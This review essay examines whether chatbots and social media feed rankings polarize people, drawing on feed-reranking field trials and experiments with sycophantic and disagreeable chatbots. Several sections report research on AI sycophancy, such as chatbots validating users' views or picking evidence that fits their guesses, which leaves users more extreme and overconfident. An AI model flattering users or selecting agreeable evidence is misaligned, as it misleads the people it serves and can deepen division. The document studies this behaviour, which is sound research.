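A friend's opinion carries some social weight, and a user may be pleased to have her own view confirmed. But one friend's opinion is weak evidence of what a whole party thinks. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents with distinct stances changed people's opinions about self-driving cars and violent video games more than one agent did. An ordinary chatbot is a single speaker, so it lacks whatever extra influence comes from numbers.

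A chatbot could also become known as belonging to one party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that most Americans in their control group did not yet have strong opinions about the politics of language models, but the researchers expect this to change. Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Elon Musk blames the training data for what he considers a left-wing bias. Some prominent Democrats worry that models reproduce human prejudice against particular groups. AI companies' campaign donations have also helped inspire a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organizers.

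If a Republican user thinks of a chatbot as a Republican product, she may take its answers as a guide to what Republicans believe. The chatbot would then give her information about her peers' views even if it never mentioned her party. Such a label would also encourage users to discount the chatbot's answers, but only partly. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned users that ChatGPT was biased against their party, those users changed their minds 28 percent less than the control group.

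The claim about peers thus holds up better than the claim about discounting. A user learns nothing about her party whether she thinks she is hearing from a company, a neutral machine or a superhuman expert. But she is likely to discount the answer only if she suspects that someone's interests or loyalties shaped it.

### Polarization without peer information

Even if the claim about peers is correct and no chatbot ever changes anyone's perceived norm, chatbots could still polarize users by changing their opinions directly. The following example has two users, who start at 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and three chatbots that affect them in different ways. The effect sizes are invented.

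| Chatbot | User who began at 4 | User who began at 6 | Gap | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Agrees with each user and moves each 0.3 outward | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Has one slant and moves both 0.3 upward | 4.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Pulls each user a tenth of the way to 5 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

None of the users in the table learns what her party thinks. The agreeing chatbot widens the gap by giving each user more reasons for what she already believed, which is consistent with the persuasive-arguments account of group polarization.

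The corporate-representative argument concerns a chatbot with one slant. Such a chatbot can change public opinion a good deal without polarizing it, if both users trust it equally. But if its slant favors higher numbers, the user at 4 has more reason to suspect bias. Suppose she moves 28 percent less than the other user, a figure borrowed from DiGiuseppe and Robison. She ends up at 4.2 while he reaches 6.3, and the gap grows to 2.1. If she ignored the chatbot, the gap would be 2.3. Discounting what the chatbot says protects her from a slant she dislikes, but it widens the gap when only one side does it.

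Users may also talk to different chatbots, or to one that agrees with them more at some times than at others. With the effects in the table, a conversation in which the chatbot agrees moves a user 0.3 away from the middle, and one in which it corrects her moves her 0.1 toward it, so one agreeing conversation cancels out three correcting ones. If agreement has a larger effect than correction, it could polarize users on average even if most conversations brought them together. If the effects were equal, the chatbot would have to agree in more than half of all conversations to polarize users on average.

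The comparison with a spokesperson also assumes that the company has a position and that its chatbot keeps to it. A human spokesperson repeats the company's position even when a reporter objects. *Technological folie à deux* notes that chatbots tend to give up a position too easily when users challenge it, and that a user who dislikes the chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation. Someone who rejects the company's position may therefore be able to get an answer she prefers. If that answer matches her politics, she is unlikely to notice any slant she ought to discount.

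### How agreeable evidence misleads a rational user

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) use a mathematical model to show that a chatbot can make a user more and more confident of a mistaken belief without flattering her, by choosing evidence that fits what she already thinks. This can happen even if she reasons correctly and has no wish to be proved right.

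The user begins with some data, *d*₀, and considers several hypotheses about how the world works. She assigns each hypothesis *h* a probability given the data, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She then picks one, *h*\*, and tells the chatbot. In the model, her chance of picking a hypothesis equals the probability she assigns it, so she names one she considers 60 percent likely 60 percent of the time.

An unbiased chatbot ignores *h*\* and gives her a new piece of evidence, *d*₁, that comes from the way the world really works. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

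*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." The rule raises the probability of hypotheses that made the new evidence likely and lowers the probability of the rest. After many rounds, the hypothesis that best predicts the evidence becomes the most probable. If the true hypothesis is among those she considers, her confidence in it approaches 100 percent.

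A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its evidence from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), which is the evidence she could expect to see if her hypothesis were true. She does not know this and updates as before. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the hypotheses she might have named and the evidence she might then have received, her belief does not change:

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

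If each kind of evidence turns up exactly as often as a user already expected, then on average it gives her no reason to change her mind. But a real user names a particular hypothesis and keeps receiving evidence that fits it, so she becomes increasingly certain of a belief she chose based only on the original data.

An example with invented numbers shows what this could mean for polarization, which Batista and Griffiths do not discuss. Suppose immigration does not lower wages, but 100 people each think there is a 60 percent chance that it does. Suppose also that 30 percent of studies find a drop in wages, whereas 70 percent would if immigration did lower them. Sixty of the people tell a chatbot that immigration lowers wages, and the other forty tell it that it does not.

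An unbiased chatbot that cites ten studies would typically show everyone three that found a drop in wages and seven that did not. All 100 people would then think there was a 5 percent chance that immigration lowers wages. A sycophantic chatbot would typically show seven studies that found a drop and three that did not to the group of 60, who would become 98 percent sure that it does. It would show the reverse to the other 40, who would fall to 5 percent. The average belief of all 100 is still about 60 percent, but people who began in full agreement are now in two camps that look hostile to each other, even though every study they read was real.

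The result depends on how often the chatbot chooses evidence to please the user. If it did so for half of the studies and chose the rest fairly, the sixty would typically see five studies on each side and stay at 60 percent. If it did so for fewer than half, they would move toward the truth, though more slowly than the forty. A mildly sycophantic chatbot could therefore inform everyone and still leave a temporary gap between the two groups.

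A user who understood what the chatbot was doing could avoid the error by ignoring its evidence. But Enke's experiment on selection neglect showed that people find this hard even when they know how a computer is choosing the numbers they see. Batista and Griffiths point to similar behavior on search engines. People who wonder about coffee may search for "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would give a fairer sample, and they don't notice that their wording has biased the results. A search engine can only select from existing pages, whereas a language model can write a new answer to fit the question.

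### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with an adapted version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. Players often guess a narrow rule, such as "even numbers that increase by 2," and test it with examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is broader, those examples fit that rule too, and each success seems to confirm the wrong guess.

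The researchers recruited 557 people through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely the guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. In each of the next two rounds, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed another sequence, and the participant guessed and rated again. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a final guess counted as correct only if it required that and nothing else.

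| Chatbot's instructions | Example or detail | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | Sequences came from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Contradict the guess | 2-8-14 for someone who guessed "increases by 2" | 14.1% |
| Be agreeable | Praise the participant's thinking, with no rule for choosing sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirm the guess | 8-10-12 for someone who guessed "increases by 2" | 8.4% |
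| Run the game, with no rule for choosing sequences | The chatbot's default behavior | 5.9% |

Participants with random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 13 to 34). The researchers had predicted that contradicting the guess would help more than confirming it. The success rates were 14.1 percent with contradiction and 8.4 percent with confirmation, a gap that could easily have been chance. The default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one, but the difference only just passed a one-sided statistical test.

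Confidence changed much more clearly. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting chatbot and by 56.8 points with random sequences. Most people in every group finished with the wrong rule, so the falls brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. The figure for random sequences is somewhat less reliable because 16 percent of that group gave no final rating, compared with 2 percent of the confirming group.

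Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one told to confirm whatever the user thinks. Their results for confidence support this better than their results for discovery. They treated two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than about 12 percentage points, which is a generous margin when the rates are 6 and 8 percent.

The default chatbot may not have been trying to please anyone. One of several explanations the researchers suggest is that it took a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. Participants who used the agreeable chatbot, which was instructed to make them feel intelligent, did no worse at finding the rule than those who used the default one. The sequences people saw probably mattered more than the praise that came with them. If so, a company could train its chatbot to stop complimenting users and still leave much of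 the problem in place.

People also did better with random sequences than with ones that contradicted each guess. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and sees 2-8-14 can switch to "increases in equal steps," which is still too narrow, while a random sequence may rule out several narrow guesses at once. This suggests that a chatbot that always argues with its users would not be the best alternative to one that always agrees, and that evidence that does not depend on the user's opinion might help them more.

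Batista and Griffiths note that their puzzle is abstract and low-stakes, and that it is hard to say how the result would carry over to politics. People hold political beliefs more firmly than guesses about numbers, so a few examples might have less effect. But companies train their chatbots to avoid giving offense, which could make them more agreeable about politics than about arithmetic. Experiments with agreeable chatbots on political topics test this more directly.

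People who see 2-4-6 in the puzzle also tend to form similar guesses, so a chatbot that confirms every guess will leave most players with the same mistake. The chatbot's agreement can drive people apart only if they start with different beliefs, as supporters of opposing parties do when they ask about immigration.

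## Field experiments that change people's feeds

If the social-learning argument is right, people who get a less biased feed should form a more accurate idea of what their group thinks and then become less polarized. Researchers can test this on real platforms by randomly assigning users to different feeds and surveying them over the following weeks. In the trials that changed affective polarization, it typically fell by one or two degrees on the 100-degree feeling thermometer. There is much less evidence that it fell because people changed their minds about what their group thinks.

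### From the 2020 trials to the reranking of hostile posts

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change users' feeds. Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one, and in another trial they removed reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements. According to the review of earlier work in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

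Later researchers worked without the platforms' cooperation by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can rearrange a web page before the user sees it. In an experiment published in Science in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used one to move hostile political posts further down the feeds of about 1,200 users of X. After ten days, affective polarization had fallen by the equivalent of 2.1 degrees. By comparison, it fell by 0.96 degrees when Levy (2021) asked social media users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing political leanings.

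### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues wanted to know whether such effects would last and whether they depended on one platform or method. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms and tested three of the entries along with two of their own. Their browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts that Facebook, Reddit or X was about to show and sent them to a server, which could reorder, delete or add posts. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' usual ranking. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election and in the week before the inauguration.

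| Ranking | What it did | People | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | 1,391 | Not significant |
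| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings, up to 15 percent of the feed | 1,444 | −0.044 SD |
| All five together | | 6,980 | −0.027 SD |

The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combined thermometer ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends in the other party. An effect of 0.027 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer toward the other party and partly because they felt cooler toward their own.

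Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so Stray and colleagues describe their result as reversing about two and a half years of growth. However, a new ranking would reduce polarization by this amount only once, and the yearly increase could continue from there. The researchers also cite a review of other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, which found an average fall of 5.4 degrees. Most of those attempts were single sessions whose effects may fade, whereas a platform can run a ranking indefinitely.

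The statistical evidence is modest too. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and the pooled effect on polarization passed the usual 5 percent threshold. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests at that threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40 percent of the time. The result is more credible because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Levy found and what Piccardi and colleagues found.

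The new feeds had no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence. They also did not detectably change how much support for partisan violence people thought there was, which was the trial's closest measure of a perceived norm. People's feelings toward the parties therefore shifted without a detectable change in this belief about others. But violence is an extreme case, and participants might have revised their beliefs about others' milder attitudes, which the survey did not ask about. Participants' trust in people in general did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100.

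The less hostile feeds had mixed effects on how long people used the platforms. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Add News ranking reduced polarization the most and also lowered these ratings the most.

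### Why the 2020 trials found nothing

One explanation is that the standard feed Guess and colleagues used for comparison may have had less misinformation than usual for part of the trial. After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* presents evidence that these changes reduced misinformation in the feed, and criticizes Guess and colleagues for not taking them into account. If so, replacing the standard feed with a chronological one would have made less difference than in ordinary times. But the criticism is about misinformation, and a feed with fewer false claims about fraud could still be full of contempt for the other party.

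The emergency measures also cannot explain a similar result on X. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users between X's ranked and chronological feeds. They found mixed effects on political opinions and no change in affective polarization, according to Stray and colleagues.

A more general explanation is that the early trials made imprecise changes to feeds. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. A referee in the peer review file of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* points out that people also spent far less time on Facebook and Instagram with the chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, and the two successful rankings in the Challenge either did the same or added material users would not normally have seen. Stray and colleagues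 also note that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy material, so removing it can do little for the average person.

The news that Add News inserted made people slightly less polarized, but that does not show that the usual ranking had made them more polarized by the same amount. Switching people between a ranked and a chronological feed comes closer to measuring the harm that ranking does, and it produced no detectable change in affective polarization on Facebook, Instagram or X. The effect of one or two degrees is better read as an estimate of how much a platform could reduce polarization by redesigning its feed.

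### Three feeds on Bluesky

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in Nature in May 2026, is the most direct field test of the social-learning argument. William Brady and his colleagues measured what participants saw, what they believed about other people and what they thought themselves. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky, a platform that resembles Twitter but lets outsiders build feeds. The eight-week trial began five or six weeks before the 2024 election. Participants agreed to log in twice a day and filled out a survey every Sunday. Of those recruited, 1,834 opened their assigned feed at least once, and 1,475 stayed active enough to be counted.

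The researchers assigned each person to one of three feeds:

- The chronological feed put the newest posts first.
- The engagement-based feed favored posts that were popular across Bluesky and similar to ones the user had engaged with before.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement-based ranking but adjusted the political posts. It moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up. It also penalized "superposters," people who posted more than five times in a day, roughly the most active 1 percent.

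#### What people saw

The engagement-based feed contained more moral, emotional, toxic and political posts than the chronological feed, whose mix was close to that of Bluesky as a whole. In a one-week pilot before the trial, 4.3 percent of the top 250 posts under engagement-based ranking were toxic, compared with 2.8 percent of the top 250 under diversified extremity and 2.9 percent of all posts. During the trial, the diversified feed again contained less toxic, moral and political content than the engagement-based one.

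Most of the extra toxicity came from accounts that participants did not follow. In the worst week, about 16 percent of posts from these accounts were toxic, compared with 10 percent of posts from accounts they did follow. The popularity of posts across the whole platform therefore contributed more to the increase than the personalized part of the ranking did. These results support the first step in the social-learning argument, that ranking by engagement selects an unrepresentative sample.

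#### What they believed about others

The second link had less support, as most of the differences were the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They had expected users of the engagement-based feed to overestimate how common toxic and political posts were on Bluesky, and to think that others found toxic posts more acceptable.

| Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed, in points on a 100-point scale | Before the election | After the election |
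|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of political posts on Bluesky | −3.2 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Estimated share of toxic posts | −3.8 | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Estimated share of emotional posts | −1.1 (not significant) | −1.7 (not significant) |
| Acceptability of posting toxic political content, in two separate ratings | −5.2 and −4.2 | −4.8 and −4.1 |
| Extremity of the user's own positions on six issues | +0.5 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |

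Both acceptability ratings fell: participants' own and their estimates of other people's. Participants with the chronological feed guessed other people's standards almost correctly, overestimating their tolerance by about 2 points. Those with the engagement-based feed underestimated it by about 3 points. People who see more insults may grow tired of them and assume that everyone else has too.

Participants' estimates of how common such posts were are even harder to reconcile with the argument. Before the election, participants with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points and the share of political posts by about 37, although their own feeds were a fairly representative sample. If people took their feed as typical, as the work on selection neglect suggests, these participants should have been nearly right. They may have remembered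 the ugly posts better than the dull ones, or judged Bluesky by its reputation. People are also poor at estimating small percentages, and participants may have considered some posts toxic that the software did not classify that way, even though the survey gave a definition.

Users of the engagement-based feed made smaller errors, despite seeing more toxic and political posts. Hashtags may be part of the reason. The most common hashtags in the political posts of the engagement-based and diversified feeds came from Bluesky's early communities of artists and readers, while those in the chronological feed were more often about politics and the news. A user who skimmed the hashtags in the first two feeds could have thought Bluesky was less political than it was.

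Participants also rated how each party felt about the other, and these results fit the argument better. According to a referee's summary in the peer review file, perceived partisan animosity fell among people with the chronological feed. A belief about what other partisans feel is closer to the peer information that is supposed to polarize people than the share of toxic posts on a website is. A feed may therefore change how much people think the parties hate each other without changing what they think is normal to post.

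The diversified feed reduced exposure to hostile posts but did not correct people's beliefs about how common they were. Compared with the engagement-based feed, it did not significantly change participants' estimates of how many posts were toxic, political, partisan or emotional. It made toxic posts seem 3 or 4 points more acceptable, which undid much of the difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds. Estimates did not improve even among participants whose feeds had lost the most moral, emotional and partisan content. But their exposure differed by only about 2.5 percentage points from that of participants whose feeds had lost little, so a stronger treatment might have worked.

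#### What they thought themselves

The researchers asked participants every week about abortion, citizenship for undocumented immigrants, gun restrictions, environmental regulation, taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance. Which feed participants saw made no detectable difference to how extreme their positions were on any issue. Before the election, average extremity on a 100-point scale was 0.46 points higher with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one (95 percent confidence interval −0.84 to 1.77). The difference on immigration was 1.02 points, which could also easily have been due to chance.

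The confidence interval for this null result excludes an effect as large as the one in the earlier worked example of two groups with biased feeds. In that example, the bias added 0.26 points to each group's distance from the midpoint on a scale from 0 to 10, or 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The example's numbers were invented, so the result does not refute the argument, but it does suggest that eight weeks of an engagement-based feed on one platform move people's positions by less than 2.6 points on the 100-point scale.

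Users' feelings may have changed more than their positions. The same referee reports that the chronological feed also lowered users' own animosity toward the other party. Another referee had warned at the planning stage that the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 SD or more, several times the size that the Challenge later found. The researchers then made perceived polarization a main outcome and kept users' own animosity as an exploratory one. A sample of this size will usually miss an effect of 0.03 SD, and when it detects one, chance has often inflated the estimate. The result on animosity agrees in direction with the X experiment and the Challenge, but it is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

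The researchers also did not find that the engagement-based feed made people more likely to like, share or write hostile posts. Participants rarely engaged with such posts, so the estimates were imprecise. For most kinds of content, the data could rule out only falls of at least 50 to 70 percent or rises of at least 100 to 175 percent, so the researchers could have missed a considerable effect on behavior.

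Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes the redesigned feed as a simple change that did not hurt users' overall experience, and participants logged in about as often whichever feed they had. The trial thus gives platforms a reason to try a less hostile ranking, though it offers little evidence that such a ranking would correct users' beliefs about one another.

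### Networks, years and ingredients

All of these trials changed the feeds of a few thousand people while nearly everyone they followed kept the usual feed. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians, journalists and other frequent posters would have a reason to write differently, and users who had become less hostile might share fewer hostile posts. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. They also note that their extension did not work on phones, where most social media use takes place, so participants still saw the ordinary feed for much of the day. Brady's participants could still use other platforms.

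These are good reasons to think the measured effects are too small, but nobody has tested by how much. Posters could also learn to game a new ranking, such as by writing attacks in the calm tone that the software ranks higher. And participants in such trials are unusual. In the Challenge, 62 percent of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way, and everyone had to use social media on a computer and keep a researcher's program on it for at least a week.

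The trials are also short compared with the process they are meant to explain. Stray and colleagues think six months is long enough for users to adjust to a new feed, since industry experience suggests that adjustment takes about three. That may be true of how people use a platform, but a few months of different posts may not undo a picture of the other party formed over many years through family, television and earlier feeds. It is also hard to tell what a lifetime of ranked feeds has already done, because researchers cannot find a comparable group of Americans who grew up without them.

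Bluesky changed during Brady's trial. Activity rose more than tenfold between August and December 2024, as people left X and the election approached. Posts by people who joined after the start of September scored 0.29 SD higher on moral outrage than posts by those who joined earlier, though they were no more toxic. All three groups of participants experienced these changes, so they do not bias the comparison between feeds, but the same trial in a quieter year might have different results.

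It is also hard to tell which feature of a feed matters. In the Challenge, moving constructive posts up did not significantly reduce polarization, but moving them up and toxic posts down did. The two rankings did not differ significantly from each other, however, so the results don't show that moving toxic posts down made the difference. Features can also interfere with one another. Brady's diversified feed was meant to promote constructive posts but contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. About a tenth of the posts that the software classed as constructive also expressed outrage, which the engagement-based feed amplified. The superposters whom the diversified feed penalized also wrote more constructively than other users, as well as more toxically.

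When a ranking removes an angry post about immigration, the user loses an argument, an insult and evidence about what other people feel, all at once. If she then feels warmer toward the other party, any of the three losses could be the reason. Only the loss of evidence about others' feelings would support the social-learning argument, and that evidence is also what a chatbot's private answer usually lacks. Brady and his colleagues planned to test statistically whether the feed affected animosity by changing perceived norms. A referee objected that they had randomly assigned people to feeds but not to perceptions, so if people who perceived more hostility also felt more of it, either could have caused the other.

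## Experiments with chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Researchers can use a chatbot to change the arguments a person hears, or their tone, without showing her anyone else's posts. They write hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that tell the chatbot how to treat the user's opinion, and randomly assign people to different versions. If people's positions move apart after these conversations, they do so with almost no new information about their peers.

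In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao compared ordinary web search with conversational search, in which a language model answers questions in a chat. People asked more one-sided questions in the chat, and their questions became even more one-sided when the chatbot voiced opinions like their own. Later researchers also measured whether people's opinions changed.

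### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on political opinions, a set of three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a sycophantic version, instructed to validate and affirm their views, and another with a disagreeable version, which questioned their beliefs and tried to open them to other perspectives. A third group discussed it with an unprompted version, which had no instructions from the researchers, and a control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain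 they were of it. A second experiment, with 1,019 people and the newer GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04, according to figures Iyer (2025) quotes in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. The unprompted chatbot had no significant effect, though the researchers had expected it to make people more extreme too.

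If supporters and opponents of gun control each moved 2.68 points further from the midpoint, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4 points. That would be issue polarization within minutes. However, participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, when the arguments were fresh.

An agreeable chatbot usually both praises the user's view and supplies facts that support it. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and chatbots based on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, separated these two behaviors. Some versions gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the participant or disagreed with her. When the chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic ones left people more extreme than the disagreeable ones did. Without facts, agreement and disagreement had about the same effect on extremity. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Both the persuasive-arguments account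 of group polarization and Batista and Griffiths's model of a chatbot that selects agreeable evidence predict this pattern.

Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although the sycophantic ones had presented the facts from only one side. People who try to discount slanted answers may therefore discount those that disagree with them instead of those that are one-sided.

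### Conviction in private quarrels

Agreement can also make people surer of themselves in disputes unrelated to politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on interpersonal conflicts with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

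People who received endorsement felt more "in the right," by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a 7-point scale in the imagined dilemmas and by 1.04 points in the real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologize or try to improve matters, by 28, 21 and 10 percent respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement.

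In one of the imagined-dilemma experiments, researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply changed their judgment just as much. This counts against the idea that users protect themselves by discounting what a chatbot tells them. However, the label didn't name a company or give people any reason to suspect a motive.

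It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because they found that people often read a "neutral" reply as implicit approval. The difference may have arisen because praise made participants more stubborn, because criticism made them more contrite, or both. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one in conflict scenarios, with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not led people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. Criticism may therefore explain much of Cheng and colleagues' result, unless people also read the impartial replies as approval.

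These experiments are evidence about conviction, not polarization, because neither finding is about groups. A woman who feels sure that her sister was wrong about a wedding, for example, has no opposing party to dislike.

### Three weeks of agreement

Many people talk to the same chatbot for months, so small effects could add up. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. For three weeks, those with a chatbot used it every other day to discuss topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits.

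The sycophantic group's certainty about their views stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, when it should have grown if each agreeable conversation had added a little conviction. They were more certain than people with the challenging chatbot but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. They also did not come to rate themselves further above the average person, whereas participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues did so after a single conversation.

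Users did come to feel more understood by the chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. Agreement could therefore have a slower effect on opinions, by making users less inclined to consult friends who would contradict them. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure political views.

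The design also made it unlikely that many participants had the same opinion reinforced repeatedly, because they could choose from 16 topics and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. That could happen to a voter who discusses immigration every week with a chatbot that remembers her views.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, tested the effect of giving a chatbot memory. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationship topics with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the model retained nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. Over the five days, people's sense of how competent, useful and close to them the model was depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization. Personalization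 made some difference to how people sought advice and what they revealed about themselves.

The trial did not cover politics, but Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues that did. Tailoring political arguments to a person's background or initial attitude increased their persuasiveness much less than changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' politics more when they could infer those politics from the conversation. Together, these results suggest that personalization affects which side a chatbot takes more than how persuasive its arguments are.

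### Chatbots that argue back

In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had a chatbot argue against people's political views. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, participants marked their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales. The researchers asked each participant to explain her view on the issue where she was most extreme, in at least three sentences. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini then argued against that view, and she had to send at least six messages before she could go on. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

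The opponents argued in different ways. A blunt version stated its counterarguments directly. A receptive version hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's points. A listening version did the same and asked questions about the participant's view. The researchers dropped the receptive version from the second experiment because it had performed much like the listening one. The table gives the pooled results of both experiments in standard deviations (SD). Positive numbers mean less polarization.

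| Comparison | Position closer to the midpoint | Warmth toward people who disagree | Favorable description of people who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening chatbot and control | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Blunt chatbot and control | 0.28 | About −0.3, by subtraction | About 0, by subtraction |
| Listening chatbot and blunt chatbot | No significant difference | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Both chatbots moved people's positions toward the middle by the same amount. The evidence is firm only when the experiments are taken together, because the groups in the first experiment did not differ significantly in their positions.

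Averaged over all participants, including the control group, who had talked about firefighters, distance from the midpoint fell by 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second, out of a possible 5. An effect of 0.27 SD is only about 0.3 points, so the control group probably moved toward the middle too. The researchers had selected each person's most extreme answer, and people who give an unusually extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time. Without a control group, this movement would have looked like persuasion.

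The chatbot's manners did affect people's feelings. People who had argued with the blunt chatbot took more moderate positions afterward, but they felt colder toward those who disagreed with them than people who had talked about firefighters did. A single argument can thus reduce issue polarization and increase hostility.

Hruschka and Appel suggest that the chatbot's politeness changed participants' feelings about other people because the warmth of the conversation carried over. Their measure of shared warmth statistically accounted for part of the effect on descriptions, but not significantly for the effect on the thermometer. Another possibility is that participants treated the chatbot's courteous case for the other side as a sample of how that side thinks. The description measure could reflect this, because participants rated how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and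 empathetic a person who disagreed would be, which depends partly on what they believe opponents are like. If so, a chatbot might change a user's picture of other people without mentioning them, and a private answer would be less distinct from peer information than it first appears.

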